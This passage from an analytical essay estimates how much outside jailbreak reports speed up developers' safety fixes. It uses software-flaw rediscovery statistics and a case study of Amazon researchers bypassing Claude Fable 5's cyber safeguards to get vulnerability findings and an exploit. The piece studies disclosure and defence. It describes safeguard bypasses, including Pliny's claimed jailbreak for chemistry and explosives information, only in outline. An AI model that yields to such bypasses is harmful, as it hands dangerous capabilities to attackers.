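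An outside auditor could prevent this by reading the whole log. She could also estimate the monthly chance that staff would find a weakness themselves, which is the quantity missing from the time-gained model. Suppose she takes 40 outside reports about an AI model that had been on sale for three months and finds that staff had already logged ten of the weaknesses. The monthly chance would be about 9%, and a report on launch day would gain about 7.5 months of a 12-month product life. She would have to count only what staff logged before each report arrived, because after that nobody can know what they would have found without it.

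### How often two groups find the same flaw

Without such audits, the nearest measurements come from ordinary software, where two 2017 studies reached quite different figures. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, analysed 207 flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The RAND researchers divided the period into equal intervals and calculated what share of the group's secret flaws other people found and made public in each one. The median was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, 40% became public.

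Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 flaws that people reported to the makers of four software products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties reported it. The rediscovery rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Google's Android operating system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that was two flaws out of 57.

These figures had already been revised downward. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the version published that July. In the revised paper, Herr and colleagues explained that some of Chrome's apparent duplicates arose because Google's automated testing system found the same flaw twice or one person reported it repeatedly. Removing such errors and adding newly accessible records lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. A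 company counting parallel discoveries of jailbreaks could easily make the same mistake, since automated attackers produce many near-copies.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what each study counted. RAND used a private group as a stand-in for a government that keeps flaws for its own use, and the group probably chose flaws that others would struggle to find. RAND also counted a rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that critics of government stockpiles worry about the flaws that criminals and other states find and keep secret (The Intercept, 2017). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* described RAND's dataset as small and possibly idiosyncratic.

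The gap is much wider over short periods. Within three months, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, at least ten times RAND's 90-day figure. Over a year, the rates are only about two to four times RAND's. People who report flaws to a company often search the same new product at the same time, with similar tools, so their duplicates come early. Reports also tend to stop once the company releases a fix, so Herr and colleagues think their rates are probably too low.

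The table converts each annual rate into a constant monthly chance and applies the time-gained formula to a report made on the day a 12-month product launches.

| Flaws studied | Found again within a year | Equivalent monthly chance | Time gained by a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% | 0.5% | 11.7 months |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 0.9% | 11.4 months |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 1.2% | 11.2 months |
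| Android | 21.9% | 2.0% | 10.7 months |

The studies' estimates differ by a factor of about four but imply almost the same gain. If jailbreaks resembled any of these flaws, an early report would protect users for nearly the whole life of the product. To cut the gain to six months, the developer's staff would have to find about 84% of such weaknesses within a year. The table may overstate the developer's chances, because the second finder in these studies could be anyone, including people outside the company. Unrecorded internal finds would have the opposite effect.

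Jailbreaks may be easier to rediscover than the flaws in either study, because anyone who can type can try one, and thousands of hobbyists do. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% of the next tier, which suggests that less severe flaws are rediscovered more often. OpenAI and Anthropic could calculate duplicate rates for jailbreaks from their own bounty programmes without revealing any findings.

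### Easy and hard weaknesses

An average rate can also mislead, because it mixes weaknesses that many people will find with others that almost nobody will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of jailbreaks are easy and the rest are hard, and that each month staff have a 50% chance of finding an easy one and a 1% chance of finding a hard one. Reporting an easy jailbreak on launch day gains about two months, and reporting a hard one gains about 11. Before anyone knows which kind it is, the expected gain is about 9.5 months.

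If a second outside group reports the same jailbreak within a month, the probability that it is an easy one rises from 20% to about 93%, and the expected gain from the first report falls to about 2.7 months. This assumes that outside groups have the same chances as staff of finding it. A duplicate report is thus strong evidence about what the developer would have done, even when it comes from someone with no connection to the developer. A researcher who wants to claim credit should therefore disclose any duplicates she hears about.

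The documented cases in language models fit this pattern. More than one outside group found the model-stealing weakness, and several people noticed ChatGPT's odd response to repetitive prompts. By contrast, nobody else is known to have recognised the training-data leak, or to have built an automated attack like AISI's before AISI did. Those two were apparently hard to find, so there is a stronger case that outsiders sped up their discovery.

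These cases can't show how often parallel discovery happens, because it becomes public only if both groups publish or the developer mentions it. The known second finders in the first two cases were also outsiders. A developer whose staff had found either weakness first would have had little reason to announce it.

### Companies with a better search tool

Rediscovery rates from 2017 may also be out of date because AI models can now search for flaws themselves. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding software flaws than any publicly available one. IBM joined in May. Members could use the model to examine their own software and open-source code, while independent researchers had only public models.

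Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the launch to measure the effect of giving a company's own staff a much better tool than outsiders have. He compared the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models, from October 2025 to September 2026. He used difference-in-differences, as in the randomised study proposed earlier, except that Anthropic chose which firms got the tool. The estimate is right only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate without the launch. As a check, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

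The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 more flaws per firm each month. When Mosk compared them with 26 large firms outside China instead, the increase was about 40%, and that estimate is less certain. The second comparison ends in May because Anthropic expanded the programme in June and some of the 26 firms may have joined. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so "more than doubled" is best read as the larger of two estimates.

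The firms' own teams accounted for much of the rise. Before access, the average Glasswing firm published about four flaws a month that its staff had found, and afterwards about 32. The typical time between reserving a number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so as far as Mosk could tell, the firms weren't releasing a backlog of old flaws.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than those with no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were no less likely to be active. But total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024.

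The 57% fall could mean that the firms' staff found flaws first that these researchers would otherwise have reported. If so, it roughly measures the share of outside finds that a well-equipped company would have made itself. But the researchers may instead have expected fewer rewards there and stopped looking. Mosk favours this second explanation, though his data record only what they found, not where they searched. He also warns that part of the fall may continue a decline that began before the launch. The absolute change is also small, at about one fewer flaw every two years for each researcher who had mostly worked on those firms' code.

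### From software flaws to jailbreaks

AI developers have the same kind of advantage as the Glasswing firms, and perhaps a larger one. Their staff can use unreleased models to search for jailbreaks, read a model's hidden reasoning and run attacks without the risk of a ban. If internal tools such as the Atlas attacker work as well as Mythos did on software, outside reports that only repeat what the tools find will become less valuable.

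Outside reports would still be useful even if internal tools improved a lot. Suppose a better tool raised the monthly chance that staff would find a given jailbreak from 2% to 16%, matching the eightfold rise in the Glasswing firms' internal finds. An outside report on launch day would then gain about 5.5 months instead of 10.8. This example favors the tool, because finding eight times as many flaws doesn't make any particular flaw eight times as likely to be found.

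The effect is probably also weaker for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A software flaw is usually a specific error that a patch removes, but a jailbreak can return in different words after the developer blocks it. Internal searching may therefore leave more for outsiders to find.

Checking results is also harder, because a grader has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, whereas a program that crashes has clearly failed. FAR.AI's automated graders missed almost a quarter of successful attacks. This difficulty may matter less than it seems, because Mosk found that disclosures of flaws no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as disclosures of other flaws.

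Companies may also start finding weaknesses faster than they can fix them. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. A developer whose automated attacker produces thousands of jailbreaks would have to decide which to fix first. An outside report might move a particular jailbreak up the list by showing that real people can find it. The researcher could then make the fourth claim set out earlier, that the fix got higher priority.

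Just as some researchers moved to other companies' code, outside jailbreakers may turn to developers that test less if internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic makes their models unrewarding to attack. A report to one of those developers should bring a fix forward by more, provided somebody reads it. The automated reply Barton-Cooper received from xAI is a reason to doubt that somebody will.

### Insiders, outsiders and shared ideas

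All these estimates assume that each discovery was made either by a company's staff or by outsiders, but many were made by both. The model-stealing paper was mostly internal work for Google and mostly outside work for OpenAI. It also had authors from ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill University, according to He's *First Model-Stealing Attack Reveals Secrets of Black-Box Production Language Models*. Its one OpenAI author could have explained the problem to colleagues directly.

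How an investigator classifies papers with both outside and developer authors can decide the result. Suppose she links 20 fixes to research papers, one for each fix. Six papers have only outside authors, five have only authors from the developer, and nine have both. Outside research gets credit for 30% of the fixes if she counts only the first group and 75% if she adds the mixed papers. Some papers state who did what, which would help her determine whether the outsiders or the employees supplied the part that the fix depended on.

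When a developer hires an outside researcher, it can gain knowledge from public research without citing it. Suppose a doctoral student publishes a jailbreak, joins a developer the next year and finds ten more. The company would log all ten as internal discoveries. Without the public research that trained her, the company might have had nobody able to find them, or it might have hired someone from ordinary computer security who did almost as well. The same person can also do both outside and internal research, as StrongREJECT co-author Sam Toyer did.

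Published methods influence internal testing too, as they did with the test set behind Anthropic's classifier thresholds. OpenAI contrasted its Atlas attacker with "most prior automated red teaming work", which it said had mostly exposed simple failures. Its staff therefore knew of that work and were trying to improve on it, but no single paper prompted the update. OpenAI also wrote that it could feed techniques used by real attackers into the same automated process. Any weakness the internal tool found that way would be partly due to outsiders' techniques.

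Shared methods make parallel discovery harder to interpret. Herr and colleagues counted two parties as separate finders even if both had used the same testing tool, which is reasonable for estimating how soon a criminal might find a flaw. They also noted that when well-known researchers keep reporting flaws in one product, others start looking there, so later discoveries aren't strictly independent. A paper on one kind of jailbreak can likewise lead a company's testers and several university groups to look for the same flaws.

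Staff may often find the same jailbreaks as outsiders because both are working from the same published papers, so frequent overlap doesn't show that a company can do without outsiders. An auditor could check by sorting outside reports according to whether the method had a public precedent. Suppose staff had already logged 16 of 20 reported jailbreaks that adapted published methods, but only two of 20 that used new ones. The overall overlap would be 45%, but the 10% overlap for new methods is a better guide to what staff would find without published research to draw on.

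## The June 2026 Fable 5 bypass

Most of the cases so far are well documented in one respect and poorly documented in the rest. Carlini's group had dates, Anthropic's 2025 post contained an admission, and Barton-Cooper ran a repeat test. Amazon researchers found a way around the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the public record of that case includes nearly every kind of evidence. But the US government also ordered Anthropic to act, which makes it harder to say what effect the finding had by itself.

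Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using those abilities, so officials had reason to take a report of a bypass seriously.

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

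| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 12 June | Amazon researchers find the bypass, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
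| 30 June | The department lifts the controls, and Anthropic describes a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access without a licence, even those living in the US or working for the company. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

### Applying the tests

Anthropic named Amazon researchers as its source, writing that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

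The main outside account of the Amazon paper's contents comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used ordinary defensive requests and several manual steps, and that this was not a real bypass. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her, and she had signed an open letter against the export controls.

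The dates pass the hoop test. Anthropic had reviewed the report by the evening of 12 June and described the finished classifier on 30 June. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, noted that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. If the researchers started after the launch, the fix took at most 21 days. With the monthly chances used earlier, 20% and 2%, the probability of an unprompted fix in that time is about 14% or 1%. The higher chance may fit Anthropic better, because it had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. The timing alone is therefore fairly good evidence that the report prompted the fix, but not conclusive.

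Anthropic's description of the fix is stronger evidence that the report prompted it. Anthropic said it had trained a classifier that "targets and blocks the behavior described in the report", and that this stopped the specific technique in over 99% of cases. General hardening might also have stopped the technique, but Anthropic would have had no reason to describe it as targeting the reported behavior.

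The 99% figure is Anthropic's own, and the company gave no figure for variants of the technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which suggests that it covers more than a few exact prompts.

This concession also makes Anthropic's account more believable. The company had an obvious interest in saying it had solved the problem, but it gained nothing by adding that the fix made its product worse for programmers, or that it had built the fix for a technique it considered minor.

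Anthropic's own testers might have found the behaviour first. Before the launch, its staff, the US government, AISI and private firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and Anthropic has not said whether any of them found it. But if they did, the company released the model without fixing the weakness, so their earlier knowledge would not explain why it did so in June. The Amazon report almost certainly determined what the new classifier targeted.

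### Would Anthropic have acted on the report alone?

Anthropic's first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026), announced no change to the safeguards and gave little sign that the company planned a fix. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities in the demonstration minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also objected to recalling a product over a "narrow potential jailbreak".

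According to The Next Web (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account, in which the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. If officials offered to let Anthropic keep the model online if it fixed the weakness, and it declined, it probably would not have acted on Amazon's report either. If they only demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes, its refusal is weak evidence of what it would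 otherwise have done over the following month.

This calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much these statements should count. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that Anthropic would have trained a targeted fix within a month of the report without government involvement. She thinks a company planning such a fix would have a 0.3 probability of publicly calling the finding minor and announcing nothing, against 0.8 for a company with no such plan. Anthropic's response therefore lowers her probability of a fix to about 27%. Sacks had clashed with Anthropic before and was defending the order, so he might well have alleged a refusal whether or not Anthropic planned a fix. If she gives his statement a likelihood of 0.6 with such a plan and 0.8 without one, the probability falls to about 22%.

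Anthropic's later explanation of its rules suggests the same thing. In July, it classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk work, much of which it expects to allow. It listed simple code repairs as harmless work that its classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic wrote this after the dispute, when it had reason to present the Amazon finding as trivial, but the explanation is consistent with what it said on 12 June.

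The single exploit is the best reason to doubt this conclusion. Under the same rules, Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so the Amazon researchers may have obtained something the company meant to prevent. Anthropic did not mention the exploit on 12 June. On 30 June it did, but added that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Moussouris described the researchers' output as scripts for testing repairs, so she and Anthropic may have been describing the same thing in different terms.

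Anthropic can also change a safeguard quickly without an order. In the week of the launch, users complained that Fable 5 limited its help with developing frontier AI models without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and made the restriction visible. However, making a restriction visible is easier than training a classifier, and the complaints were about a safeguard that was too strict.

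Moussouris had also said that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The technique could be blocked, but doing so caused more false alarms, which supports her second point. A company that thought a finding minor, and whose chosen expert opposed a fix, would probably have accepted the weakness or left it for routine retraining rather than building a dedicated classifier in under three weeks.

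### What the government pressure caused

Pressure seems to have affected both whether Anthropic made the fix and how thorough it was. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the company's engineers came to Washington wanting to show that they had already resolved the issue and were only fine-tuning. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the changes not good enough, and Anthropic made further fixes.

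If the official is right, government testers contributed a second technical finding, that the first repair was inadequate. Anthropic does not mention this in its account and says that CAISI found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The accounts may be compatible, since a strong system can still let one technique through. The official also had an interest in showing that the intervention had improved the product.

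The table sets out what would probably have happened with and without each cause. Only the bottom right-hand cell describes something that happened.

| | Without a government order | With a government order |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the Amazon report** | No classifier for this behaviour | Limits on who could use the models, but no particular technique to block |
| **With the Amazon report** | A slow fix or none | A targeted classifier within 18 days |

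OpenAI's experience that month roughly illustrates the top right-hand cell. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, but they did not link the request to any particular jailbreak. Pressure alone can delay a launch, but engineers can't learn from it which behaviour to block.

On this reading, neither the report nor the order was enough on its own, which is the reverse of overdetermination. The two were also connected, because Jassy's conversation with Bessent helped set off the order. The report therefore influenced the classifier in two ways, by showing Anthropic what to block and by bringing in officials who insisted on blocking it. Without the report, the order might not have been issued either.

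It is unclear how much of the order would have happened without the bypass report, because the government had other motives. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before the launch, after a dispute over which organisations could use Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another reason in its title. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials in the hours before the order. What they said is not public. They may have reported the same bypass or other weaknesses, or just expressed general alarm.

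The official documents do not settle whether the classifier was a condition of lifting the controls. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter of 12 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) reports that when he withdrew them, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger of the technology reaching the wrong hands). His second letter recorded Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for its models and to report malicious activity. The evidence that the classifier was a condition comes from the unnamed US official and Anthropic's description of events.

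The benefit to safety is less clear than the cause. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. Someone who tries the Amazon technique may therefore still get much the same help. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, which would make the benefit larger, but they have not published their evidence. Meanwhile, defenders went without Fable 5 for 19 days. Kahn reported that about 100 security professionals had signed the open letter against the controls by 15 June.

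### A disputed jailbreak and a loosened safeguard

Shortly after the launch, the jailbreaker Pliny posted on X that he had got Fable 5 to give useful information on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. According to the company, Pliny had persuaded the model not to refuse but had not bypassed the separate classifiers, which are the main protection against the most dangerous requests.

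The dispute is partly about definitions. Refusal training is also a safeguard, so getting past it can count as a jailbreak. Whether this bypass counts as one depends on the content of the answers, and Anthropic has a stake in how it judges them.

Pliny's claim is a useful comparison for attribution. Anthropic played down both findings in the same week, but it is known to have built a fix only for the one that reached the Treasury Secretary. That fits the view that pressure prompted the fix. The comparison is loose, because Amazon's researchers did get a response that the classifiers should have blocked, if only as a precaution, while Pliny apparently did not. Anthropic may also have used his prompts in later training without saying so.

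Anthropic's next major change to Fable 5's safeguards loosened them. The company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. Experts inside and outside the company advised on the rules, so outsiders influenced this safeguard through their advice rather than through a jailbreak.

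A researcher who tested only Fable 5's behaviour could easily misread the August change. If a biology prompt that was blocked in July worked in August, she might think she had found a new jailbreak or that Anthropic had neglected its defences. The change also shows that Anthropic was inclined to narrow a deliberately broad block once a model was on sale, and it promised similar refinements to the new cyber classifier. This is some further evidence that Anthropic would not have widened its cyber blocks that summer on its own initiative, although it considers biology and cybersecurity to carry different risks.

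### How far the case applies to ordinary papers

The government had never used these export powers in this way before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carried a Reuters report. Amazon was also an unusual company to find the bypass, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to Anthropic's models and was one of the first partners to use Mythos. Amazon's chief executive was already due to speak to the White House that Thursday, and he reached the Treasury Secretary the same day.

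A university group with the same paper would have had none of this. Anthropic reads such reports and might have replied, and the group would probably have learned that the company considered the finding minor. Barton-Cooper got an automated message when he reported chemical-weapons guidance from another company's model, which was a far more alarming finding. The speed of the Fable 5 fix therefore does not show how quickly developers respond to academic work.

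The case also cannot show what academic papers contribute through slower routes. The Amazon researchers gave their report to the developer privately, so other groups could not build on it. Published research can supply several companies with benchmarks, training examples and methods for years, with or without an emergency. An investigator who expected all research to have its effect this way would look for a fix within three weeks and miss most of what papers might do.

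The order also made the record clearer than usual. Anthropic had to explain to customers why the model had become unavailable and why it was safe to bring back, so it named the source, described the weakness and gave a success rate for the fix. Without the order, it might have retrained a classifier without telling anyone, and Amazon's researchers might not have known whether their work had prompted the change.

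The episode may still have made it easier for ordinary researchers to get Anthropic's attention. When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic opened its HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks, announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and began work on its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a later academic report gets a quicker answer through that channel, the Amazon report and the officials who acted on it will deserve some of the credit.
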